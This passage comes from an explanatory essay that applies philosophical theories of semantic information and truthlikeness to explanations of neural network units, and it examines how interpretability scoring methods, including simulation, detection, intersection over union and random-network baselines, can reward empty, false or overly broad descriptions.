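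Floridi has made a similar concession. A blog post called *False Information* quotes his comparison with botany, in which tomatoes are fruit even if cooks say otherwise. He suggests that those who still find the thesis counterintuitive can assume that its supporters are talking about "premium semantic information". Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about a word. *A Floridian dilemma* reaches this conclusion by applying the philosopher David Chalmers's method for detecting verbal disputes to the debate between Floridi and critics such as Don Fallis.

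One of Lundgren's objections is more than verbal. It concerns the sentence "This is not semantic information", which is assumed to be well-formed and meaningful. If it is true, it meets all of Floridi's conditions, so it is information, which makes it false. If it is false, it fails the truth condition, so it isn't information, which makes it true. Without the truth condition, the sentence would count as information and so would simply be false. A supporter of the thesis could call the sentence meaningless, but people understand it. A supporter could also ban sentences that describe themselves or each other as information, but Lundgren thinks that such a ban would exclude many ordinary sentences too. Like Ferguson's paradoxes, the objection counts against the thesis as a general definition, but it hardly affects descriptions of neurons, which don't refer to themselves.

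Lundgren's example of contradictory witnesses matters more in practice. If information must be true, a jury that hears two conflicting testimonies can't say which is information until it has decided whom to believe. Lundgren finds it more natural to say that both are information and one is false. Similarly, if information must be true, OpenAI would have had to test all of its machine-written explanations of neurons before it could say which were information.

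Lundgren's solution is to separate being information from being informative. A statement needs only meaning to be information, but how informative it is can depend on its truth. Floridi draws a similar distinction but uses the two terms the other way round. He would call "exactly the dogs" informative but not information, while Lundgren would call it information that is less informative because it is false, or perhaps not informative at all. On both accounts, the label makes a definite claim about the unit, and part of that claim is wrong. Someone grading explanations needs to keep track of both facts, whichever terminology they use.

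### How close to the truth?

Many false statements are useful because they are partly true. Coghill repeats an example of Floridi's in which a man phones a garage and says, "My wife left the car lights on overnight, and now the battery is flat." The man had left them on himself, so his statement is false, but the mechanic still learns the relevant facts, that the lights were left on and the battery is flat. Floridi responds that only the true part of such a statement is information. Applying this to an explanation of a neural network requires knowing which part of the explanation is true.

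Philosophers of science had already studied a related problem. In 1963, Karl Popper introduced truthlikeness, or closeness to the whole truth, partly so that he could say that science progresses when it replaces one false theory with a better one. His definition failed because, under it, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another, as Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974. Later definitions start from the distance between possible states. On the six pictures, the distance between two firing patterns is the share of pictures on which they differ.

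Tichý and Graham Oddie developed a method that averages the distance between the actual pattern and each pattern a statement leaves open, then subtracts that average from 1. "Exactly the dogs" leaves one pattern open, which is wrong about one of the six pictures, so its truthlikeness is 0.83. The patterns that "all the pets, perhaps more" leaves open are wrong about 1.5 of the six pictures on average, so its truthlikeness is 0.75.

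Martin Frické proposed in 1997 that measures of this kind could serve as measures of information, and D'Alfonso developed the idea. On this view, a false statement can be more informative than its true negation. For example, "exactly the dogs" scores 0.83, while its negation scores 0.49. D'Alfonso also divides a false statement into information and misinformation that add up to 1, so "exactly the dogs" would be 0.83 information and 0.17 misinformation.

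Cevolani says Floridi's slogan "information encapsulates truth" could mean that informative statements must be true, truthlike, or partially true. On the first reading, a natural measure scores a true statement by its content and a false one at zero. Cevolani rejects this reading because Floridi's own measure gives most false statements a positive score. He prefers partial truth, which he measures as 1 minus the distance from the actual pattern to the farthest pattern that the statement leaves open. That distance is how wrong a person who believed the statement could be at worst.

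| The unit fires on... | True? | Content if true, otherwise 0 | Floridi's ι | Truthlikeness | Partial truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly the pets | yes | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all the pets, perhaps more | yes | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| exactly the dogs | no | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| the cat, perhaps more | yes | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| exactly the cat and the wild animals | no | 0 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
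| something | yes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |
| only animals | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| exactly the wild animals | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these columns is right for every purpose. Truthlikeness gives 0.5 to "only animals", which says nothing about the unit. Cevolani explains that an empty statement amounts to suspending judgement, which is better than believing something badly wrong. This makes sense for someone choosing what to believe, but a catalogue full of empty labels would average 0.5. D'Alfonso suggests setting the score of tautologies to zero. That wouldn't change the score of "something", which also gets 0.5 but isn't a tautology, because it rules out one pattern.

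Partial truth handles empty statements well but fails to penalise invented detail. "The cat, perhaps more" makes one claim, which is true. "Exactly the cat and the wild animals" adds five false claims but has the same partial truth. Adding claims to a statement never lowers its partial truth, because extra claims can only rule out patterns that the statement left open. A verbalizer trained to maximise partial truth would therefore not be penalised for making up details. Adding the five false claims does lower truthlikeness, from 0.58 to 0.17.

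The averaging method also gives odd results, because it can score a vaguer true statement above a stronger one. "Exactly the pets or exactly the wild animals" is true and has a truthlikeness of 0.5. Adding "or exactly the dogs" makes the statement vaguer but raises its truthlikeness to 0.61. In a language with three basic claims, D'Alfonso counted 2,187 pairs of true statements in which one implies the other, and the stronger statement has the lower score in 366 of them. Ilkka Niiniluoto's measure avoids this problem, but it requires choosing two weights.

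Closeness to the truth also depends on how one divides up the inputs. "Exactly the dogs" is closer to the truth than "exactly the cats" because there are two pictures of dogs and one of a cat. If the two dogs counted as a single item, each label would be wrong about one of the five items, and they would tie. D'Alfonso allows some basic claims to have more weight than others, which could correct for this, but for a real network someone would have to decide which inputs matter most.

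D'Alfonso also disagrees with Floridi and Coghill about contradictions. If someone adds the denial of one fact to a database of 100 true facts, the database becomes inconsistent, but it would be strange to call it as uninformative as a bare contradiction. D'Alfonso handles such cases with a logic in which a claim can be both true and false. Similarly, an explanation of a large circuit in a neural network could contradict itself about one neuron and still be right about the rest.

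### Useful simplifications

Some falsehoods in science are deliberate. The theory of ideal gases, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls these "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they contribute to understanding. Will Fleisher applies a similar idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics object that many methods in explainable AI explain an opaque system with a simpler one that works differently, and so produce mere rationalisations. Fleisher replies that these methods are like idealised scientific models, which can provide genuine understanding of their subjects even though they misrepresent them in some respects.

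Many explanations of networks are idealised in this sense. Describing a unit as either firing or silent ignores the size of its activation. The account of how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" leaves out most of the circuit, but it helps us predict that suppressing the "Texas" neurons will change the answer.

Floridi's word "truthful" might seem to allow explanations that are only approximately true, since a flat map of a round Earth can be truthful enough. Lundgren objects that whether something counts as information would then depend on how people want to use it, so Newton's mechanics would be information in some situations and not in others. He prefers to say that Newton's theory is always information but is more informative for some applications than for others. This view also suits explanations of neural networks. A rough label may be good enough for finding neurons to study further,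 but not nearly good enough for deciding which ones to suppress.

The comparison with physics doesn't justify every inaccurate explanation. Physicists know a good deal about when the ideal gas law fails, for example at high pressure. If a language model writes a label like "dogs" and no one tests it, no one knows when the label fails. Readers can't tell from its wording whether it is a helpful simplification or a mistake.

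An explanation can also meet a strict truth requirement by stating how far it can be trusted. "The unit fires on exactly the dogs" is false, but "The label 'dogs' is right about at least five of the six pictures" is exactly true. The second statement leaves seven patterns open, the one that the label describes and the six that differ from it on a single picture. If all patterns are equally likely, it contains 3.2 bits, a little over half of the 6 bits in a complete description and about as much as "all the pets, perhaps more". Making such a statement responsibly requires comparing the label with the unit's firing. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the label is wrong about one picture or four.

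## Can an explanation inform someone who already has all the weights?

A network's weights are the numbers it learns during training and uses in all its later arithmetic. Together, the weights and an input determine every activation. So under Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, an explanation that makes a true claim about those activations adds no information for an ideal receiver who has the weights and the input. Yet interpretability researchers usually have the weights and still want explanations.

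### The argument from the weights

Relative content is what a statement j adds to a statement i that the reader already knows. When i implies j, the two together exclude exactly the states that i excludes alone, so

cont(j/i) = cont(i and j) − cont(i) = 0

In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's example from geometry, the theorem that a triangle's three medians meet at one point contains no information relative to Euclid's axioms.

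In the six-picture example, let i state the network's weights and the value of every pixel, and let j be "the unit fires on the first three pictures and no others". An ideal receiver can work out j from i, because nothing outside i affects whether the unit fires, so the information in j drops from 6 bits to none. Watson and Floridi's *The Explanation Game* calls a trained model "complete" because outside factors have no influence on its predictions, and "precise" because the same input always gives the same output. Language models often choose their next word at random, but the same text still gives the same activations. The weights also imply what would happen if someone suppressed a group of neurons, so claims about causes inside the network give an ideal receiver no information either.

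If a receiver knows everything about the activations, their information *i* leaves only one state open. Only false claims about the activations have content relative to *i*, because they exclude that state.

The argument applies to claims about numbers, but "the unit fires on exactly the pets" is also a claim about pets. Information about which animals people keep at home is in neither the weights nor the pixels. Suppose the language has a second predicate, "shows a pet", and the reader has no idea which pictures it applies to. There are now twelve basic facts and 4,096 possible states, and "fires on exactly the pets" is true in 64 of them, so it contains 6 bits. A reader who has worked out the firing pattern from the weights still gets all 6 bits, by learning that the first three pictures show pets and the others don't. A reader who knows which pictures show pets, but not how the unit fires,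 also gets 6 bits, while a reader who knows both gets none.

So the explanation can inform someone who has all the weights, but the new information is about the pictures, and captions would supply it just as well. This accounts for little of the value of explanations, because most people can already see whether a picture shows a dog. Other claims also need facts from outside the network. For example, how often a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge will be active in ordinary use depends on how often people write about the bridge, which the weights don't imply.

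### The scandal of deduction

By the same reasoning, no valid deduction yields new information. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", echoing C. D. Broad, who had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, quote Hintikka's remark that any clever first-year student could ask what the point of logic and mathematics would then be.

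Carl Hempel answered that a theorem can be psychologically new to us although its content is not objectively new. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a suitable notation would let us see by inspection whether one proposition follows from others. For simple logic, a truth table is such a notation, but its length doubles with every additional basic claim. D'Agostino and Floridi point out that there is almost certainly no fast method for all cases. They find it odd to say that a conclusion is "contained" in its premises if nobody could ever derive it from them.

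Hintikka proposed two kinds of information, depth information and surface information. Hintikka (2005), *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, explains that we can't always tell from a proposition which alternatives it excludes, because some possibilities are merely apparent and it takes inference to see that they are impossible. Depth information doesn't depend on these apparent possibilities. Like Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, it is the same for logically equivalent statements. Surface information does depend on them, so deduction can increase it. He suggests measuring it by how hard it is to eliminate the apparent possibilities. But D'Agostino and Floridi note that his original proposal covers only some deductions about relations between individuals. It doesn't help with a language that has only one-place predicates, like that of the six pictures.

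D'Agostino and Floridi instead ask whether a deduction requires "virtual information", meaning suppositions that go beyond what the reasoner knows. Say we know that a new picture shows a dog or a cat. If we learn that it doesn't show a dog, we can conclude directly that it shows a cat. But if we learn only that the unit fires for dogs and for cats, then to conclude that it fires for this picture, we have to suppose that the picture shows a dog, then suppose that it doesn't, and find that the unit fires either way.

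A deduction without suppositions has depth 0 and counts as uninformative. One with suppositions nested k deep has depth k. For any fixed k, a computer can check whether a conclusion follows within depth k in time that grows no faster than n^(2k+2), where n is the size of the problem. As k increases, the method covers more of classical propositional logic. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) therefore describes the ideal agent as one that real agents can approximate more closely as their computational resources grow. D'Agostino and Larese (2023), in *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction*, extend the approach to first-order logic, where they also measure how many individuals a reasoner has to consider together.

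This repair has an awkward result for networks. We can write a network as an enormous circuit of logical operations. Once the input is known, each operation's result follows from earlier results without any suppositions. Calculating an activation therefore has depth 0, even if it takes billions of steps, and its result counts as uninformative. Proving a claim about all possible inputs, however, may require suppositions. To show that a unit stays inactive on every picture with a dark top half, someone might have to suppose that a pixel in the bottom half is bright, then that it is dark, and so on for many pixels. The theory can thus explain why a general claim informs someone who has the weights, but not why a single activation does, even though people with pencil and paper struggle with long calculations as well as with nested suppositions.

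### What a limited reader can use

Another approach starts from what the reader can predict. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

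Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reader can carry out. The usable information that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any method f in V can achieve, where f[x](y) is the probability f assigns to the actual outcome y after seeing x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictions made without X. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message about an opponent's plans raises the information a person can use, even though it never raises the message's mutual information with those plans.

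For most people, a network's weights are like an encrypted message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) includes a conditional version of the measure, which is the information one source provides beyond another. When the second source is the weights, this is the counterpart to relative content for a reader with limited computing power. Someone who can't run the network gets almost nothing from the weights, so the label "pets" is nearly as informative as it would be without them. But the label adds nothing about any picture that a reader with a suitable computer has time to run through the network.

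The reader's limits also change how false labels score. The table compares a reader who can use a label in any way with one who can trust it to any degree or ignore it, but never takes it to mean the opposite. This second reader also trusts the label's claims about firing and silence equally.

| Label | Any use of the label (mutual information) | Trust it or ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| "pets" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
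| "dogs" | 0.46 bits | 0.35 bits |
| "wild animals" | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| "animals" | 0 bits | 0 bits |

"Wild animals" no longer scores the same as "pets", although the definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. We can also score individual pictures with the pointwise version of usable information that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes, which is negative when the reader would have done better without the input. For the trusting reader, "dogs" scores 0.74 bits on each of the five pictures it describes correctly and −1.58 bits on the cat.

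But these scores assume that the reader uses the best method in V, and finding that method requires data on the unit's actual firing. Someone who has only the label "wild animals" can't know to ignore it, and if they trust it, they will be wrong about all six pictures. Limiting V lets us estimate usable information reliably from examples, as Xu and colleagues prove, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. They also show that if the reader can make only linear predictions with a fixed, bell-shaped distribution of errors, usable information is proportional to the fraction of variance explained, a familiar score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

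Usable information depends on someone choosing what to predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much a limited observer could learn from data, whatever they want it for. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they pick the program P\* that gives the shortest total description of the data X. The total includes the program's own length and the average number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. These two parts are

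S_T(X) = |P\*|

H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/P\*(X)

S_T is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, or what looks random to this observer. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string whose Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed. To an observer with a realistic amount of time and no access to the seed, nearly all of the string looks random and there is almost nothing to learn. Such an observer can learn much more from Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules update a grid of cells, because its patterns include objects that move and interact predictably. An unlimited observer could simulate the grid, but a limited one does better by learning about the objects. An explanation in terms of pets helps people similarly, because it saves them from following the pixels through the network.

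Epiplexity can also vanish when the observer starts with too much information. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that when a simulator is used to teach risk models about market crises, the epiplexity of its data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. A network's weights correspond to that code, and its activations to the simulated data. A learner with time to run the network can describe its activations perfectly with a very short program, "run these weights on this input", which brings us nearly back to the zero of the 1952 theory. A learner with less time still has structure to find in the activations. Epiplexity measures how much, but it doesn't grade any particular explanation, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not measure whether the structure matters for a given task.

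### Shorter explanations

A complete list of activations is accurate but long, so we might prefer the shortest explanation that is accurate enough. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this standard to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and also sends a decoder, once, that turns features back into activations. The description length is the number of bits in the whole message. If L features are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, the cost for each token (a word or part of a word) is at most about

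L × (B + log₂ D)

One autoencoder trained on GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time. Identifying the active features and giving each value to 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, though this comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, which recovers only 93 per cent of the variance. At the other extreme, a code could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues say this code would take 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the number of bits for the value by the number needed to identify the feature, instead of adding them. The autoencoder's code is shorter on either figure.

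Researchers usually train autoencoders to keep as few features active as possible, which can give different results from minimising description length. Suppose two unrelated concepts each appear in 10 per cent of inputs. An autoencoder could have one feature for each concept, or three features, for the first concept alone, the second alone, and both together. With three features, fewer are active on average (0.19 per input instead of 0.2), but the description is slightly longer (0.95 bits instead of 0.94). Minimising description length therefore favours two features, unless the concepts occur together often enough to justify a separate feature for the combination. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits with similar error. Those with very few active features had learned something close to whole digits, and those with many had learned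 small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description had learned pen strokes, which many digits share.

A short code can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require "independent additivity", which means that a person must be able to understand each feature separately and then combine the results. Without this, a person interpreting 25,000 features would have more than 300 million pairs to consider.

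But if the friend already has GPT-2's weights, we can send just the text, and the friend can run the model on it to recover every activation exactly. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the text takes at most 15.6 bits per token, about a ninetieth of the autoencoder's 1,405. The text is the best compression of the activations, but it doesn't explain them. Description length identifies good explanations only if we assume that the friend doesn't have the weights or can't use them.

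It also measures the features, not the words people use for them. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the features as the explanation and acknowledge that putting them into ordinary language would take a further step. Changing a feature's label from "pets" to "wild animals" would not change the code or its length.

People also want more from an explanation than shortness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the Explanatory Virtues Framework for choosing between competing explanations. This choice comes up in practice, because researchers have found two apparently valid explanations of the same model. The framework's criteria come from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science: Bayesian, Kuhnian, Deutschian and nomological. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to clustering, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis of circuits, and compact proofs, which use knowledge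 of a model's internals to guarantee its performance. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation (accounting for several observations together) and appeals to general laws. By these criteria, a separate accurate label for each of GPT-2's neurons could still be a poor explanation of GPT-2, because nothing would connect the labels.

### Alice, Bob and the complete formula

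For Watson and Floridi, how good an explanation is depends partly on who receives it. In their game, Alice wants to know why a model made a particular prediction, such as calling a picture a cat, and Bob helps her. Bob could give her the network's complete formula, which is perfectly accurate, but she couldn't use it to work out what the network would do with a slightly different picture. Floridi's theory of information requires information to be true, but he agrees here that an explanation can be true and still not give Alice what she needs.

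Bob instead builds a simpler model of the network's behaviour near the case in question, in terms Alice has chosen, such as curves and edges instead of pixels. Alice asks him what would happen if various things were different, until she can predict his answers herself. The explanation gets three scores. Accuracy depends on how far Bob's model departs from the network, simplicity depends on how far Alice's predictions depart from Bob's model, and relevance depends on how well Alice expects her best available action to turn out.

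The third score exists because an explanation can be accurate and simple but irrelevant. Suppose a bank lends only to people who are white or wealthy, and it rejects Alice, who is black and poor. The bank tells her it rejected her because of her finances. This is true, since it would have accepted her if she had been wealthy, but it would also have accepted her if she had been white. The law in this example prohibits discrimination by race but not by wealth, so the bank left out the reason she could act on.

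These scores do identify unusable explanations. The complete formula gets a perfect score for accuracy but fails on simplicity, because Alice can't predict anything with it. But an explanation no longer has one score for everybody. Watson and Floridi accept this, and doubt that any notion of simplicity independent of the reader makes sense. Two laboratories can still measure simplicity in the same way if they agree on who Alice is and which questions she must answer, because they can then both count her mistakes. They would need a similar agreement about V to compare usable information, and about a language and probabilities to compare cont.

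Relevance is less reliable, because it depends on what Alice comes to believe. Watson and Floridi illustrate expected utility with a man deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth −2 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If he thinks the chance of rain is 50%, taking the umbrella is the better choice, with an expected utility of 0. If a false forecast convinces him that rain is certain, his expected utility rises to 1, although on a dry day he actually gets −1. A false explanation could raise its relevance score in the same way, so relevance is reliable only alongside a check on accuracy.

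Watson and Floridi also keep the three scores separate. They look for the explanations that no other explanation beats on one score without doing worse on another. For the six pictures, "pets" is as accurate as the complete formula and far simpler, so the formula is ruled out. For a real network, every short explanation is likely to be a little inaccurate. Unless someone sets a minimum for simplicity, the complete formula then remains among the best explanations, even though it is useless to Alice.

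## Do the scores given to neuron and feature descriptions catch empty and false ones?

Some scores catch empty and false descriptions, but the common ones tend to miss descriptions that are much too broad. A high score also doesn't show that a description captures anything the network learned, because descriptions of features in networks with random weights can get high scores.

### How a description gets a score

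To describe a unit, researchers have a language model read texts on which the unit fires strongly and say what they have in common. A person or another language model then uses only this description to predict how the unit responds to other texts. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

In 2023, OpenAI used simulation scoring to rate its descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. GPT-4 predicted an activation for every token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Simulating every token takes a lot of compute, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scores that take less. Researchers now often use detection, in which a language model picks out the texts that activate the unit, or fuzzing, in which it judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the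 unit. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons and then classified 20 new texts for each, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. It was right 87 per cent of the time for a network designed to have few active neurons and 57 per cent for a conventional one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 studies' evaluation methods into a common form. Each method compares a unit's activations on a set of inputs with a record of which inputs the description applies to. The methods differ in the formula used for the comparison, who decides whether the description applies, which inputs are used, and whether they look at whole inputs or at single words or pixels.

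In this form, the label "animals" means "exactly the animals", which is false of the six-picture unit, rather than "only animals", which is empty. So these scores can penalise an empty label only by treating it as a false one. It can be harder to tell what real descriptions cover. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is just as unclear.

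### Too broad and too narrow

Precision is the share of the inputs covered by a description that activate the unit. Recall is the share of the activating inputs that the description covers. Some papers swap the two names. Intersection over union, which La Rosa and Gilpin used to score logical formulas, is the number of inputs that are both covered and activating, divided by the number that are covered, activating or both. The table gives these measures for the six-picture unit, along with correlation and Floridi's degree of informativeness, ι, which depends here only on the number of errors.

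| Label | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union | Correlation | Pictures wrong | Floridi's ι |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pets" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "dogs" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.97 |
| "cats" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.89 |
| "animals" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | undefined | 3 | 0.75 |
| "wild animals" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 0 |

For a feature that fires on pets, the description "animals" has the same recall as "pets", and "dogs" has the same precision as "pets". EleutherAI, a research group, describes a real feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall.

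Intersection over union puts "pets" first, but it ranks "animals" above "cats", whereas Floridi's measure ranks "cats" higher. "Animals" covers all three pictures that activate the unit, but also three that don't. "Cats" covers only one of the pictures that activate it and no others, so it makes two errors rather than three. "Animals" is therefore more useful for finding everything that activates the unit, and "cats" for guessing whether a random picture will.

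"Animals" is still a poor label to reward, because it applies to every picture, so it can't help anyone tell which ones activate the unit. If a label covers every input, its intersection over union equals the share of inputs on which the unit fires. That share is 0.5 here, but it would be close to zero for most real units.

### Units that rarely fire

Counting errors works badly for units that rarely fire, which includes most features. Suppose a unit fires on 3 of 1,000 inputs. The description "never fires" is wrong about only those three, so its error rate is 0.003 and Floridi's ι is 1 − 0.003², or almost exactly 1.

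| The unit fires on... | Inputs wrong | Floridi's ι | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly the right three | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| one of the three | 2 | 0.999996 | 0.33 |
| nothing | 3 | 0.999991 | 0 |
| the right three and five others | 5 | 0.999975 | 0.38 |
| everything | 997 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

When a unit fires on only three of 1,000 inputs, the description "nothing" scores higher than one that covers all three plus five wrong ones, although the second would be far more useful to someone studying the unit. Almost any narrow description is right about nearly all of the 997 inputs on which the unit is silent, and the score gives each of them as much weight as an input on which the unit fires. Squaring the error rate, as Floridi does, makes the differences between scores even smaller. Intersection over union avoids the problem by leaving out inputs that the description doesn't cover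 and on which the unit is silent.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory does better here than Floridi's, provided the probabilities reflect how rarely such units fire. If a reader gives the unit a 0.3 per cent chance of firing on each input, independently of the others, "never fires" contains only 4.3 bits and the exact description contains 29.5. But a description that named three wrong inputs would also contain 29.5 bits.

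### Which measures pass two simple tests?

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity tests for scoring formulas. Both start from a correct list of the inputs to which a description applies. The missing-labels test deletes about half of the entries at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, as if it were too broad. A good formula should score each altered list lower than the original.

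They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that fired on anything from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A formula passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of the units in every version of the tests. Five of the 18 formulas passed.

| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | correlation; cosine similarity (like correlation, but without first subtracting the averages); F1 (which combines precision and recall); intersection over union; area under the precision-recall curve |
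| Miss descriptions that are too narrow | precision; mean difference in activation between inputs that fit the description and those that don't; reversed versions of balanced accuracy and AUC, which predict the description from the firing |
| Miss descriptions that are too broad | recall; balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on firing inputs and on silent ones); AUC (how often a firing input gets a higher prediction than a silent one); correlation on a sample rich in strong activations |
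| Fail both tests | accuracy; correlation between ranks, with either way of sampling |
| Inconclusive | a weighted form of mutual information; a reversed version of the area under the precision-recall curve |

Most of the failures come from units that rarely fire. In the missing-labels test, accuracy (the share of inputs that a description gets right) dropped for only 24 per cent of the real units. Floridi's measure, ι, wasn't among the 18 measures tested, but for complete descriptions it depends only on accuracy and is even less sensitive. If a unit fires on 1 per cent of inputs, deleting half of a perfect list of those inputs lowers accuracy by 0.005 and ι by 0.000025, so ι would fail the test. Intersection over union drops by 0.5 however rarely the unit fires.

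Oikarinen and colleagues treat the tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also used units whose function they knew to check how reliably each formula ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. Intersection over union and F1, which always rank descriptions in the same order, scored 0.81, and recall scored 0.67. Most of these units were in the networks' final layers, and hidden units may behave differently.

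### How the choice of examples hides errors

Even a good scoring formula can miss errors if the examples are badly chosen. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the GPT-2 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulations. For each description, they generated sentences that fitted it and searched a body of text for words that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, so a higher score didn't mean a better description.

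The simulation score used ten texts per neuron, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that at least one of the five random texts will mention it. The description would nearly always get a perfect score, although one of its two years is wrong. This is why correlation fails the extra-labels test when the sample includes many strong activations.

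Tests with human raters have a similar weakness. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that many tests show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which amounts to measuring recall. It recommends measuring correlation across all inputs instead.

Detection with equal numbers of firing and silent texts doesn't solve the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 of each, with the silent ones chosen at random. Suppose a feature fires on 0.3 per cent of texts, and its label fits all of those and nine times as many others. The label would fit all 50 firing texts and only one or two of the silent ones, so it would score about 0.99, even though nine out of ten ordinary texts that fit it would not activate the feature. A label that fits only half of the firing texts and none of the silent ones would score 0.75. Accuracy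 on such a sample estimates balanced accuracy, so the test penalises narrow labels heavily and broad ones hardly at all.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can correct this and still oversample strong activations if they weight the results by how common each kind of input is. Researchers can also measure recall on existing texts and precision on texts written to fit the description, as Huang and colleagues did. However, checking a whole dataset takes more work than checking a few strong activations, which is one reason recall has been so popular.

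### Good scores for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether descriptions of a trained network's features score better than descriptions of a random network's. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained autoencoders on versions of each model with random weights, which were either the model's weights before training or random numbers that replaced its trained weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder and made the predictions for the fuzzing test.

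In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word. These scores were close to chance, so the method doesn't give high scores to everything.

Many features of the random networks fired on a single word. In an untrained version of the largest model, one fired on "papers", whether in "abrasive papers" or in a sentence about proofreading. Its machine-written description mentioned the word but added that it often refers to written documents. Another random network had a feature whose top examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its description was about people or things with authority over something, which is wrong. In later layers, features of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, and some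 of these broader features also had accurate descriptions, but an average score doesn't show this difference.

A true description of the "papers" feature is still about the network's activations, so it isn't off-target. But it gives little information about this network in particular, because many other networks could produce a similar feature from the same text. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a sparse structure, with each word or concept appearing only occasionally, and that random weights largely preserve it. If so, the description is informative mainly about the text, and about the fact that the network passes on differences between words. The score doesn't test the further conclusion that the network has learned the concept of a paper.

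Heap and colleagues point out that a random network performs some computation, which an autoencoder might be describing correctly. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers consider the results valid but partly a product of how the descriptions were generated and scored. The commenter wasn't surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

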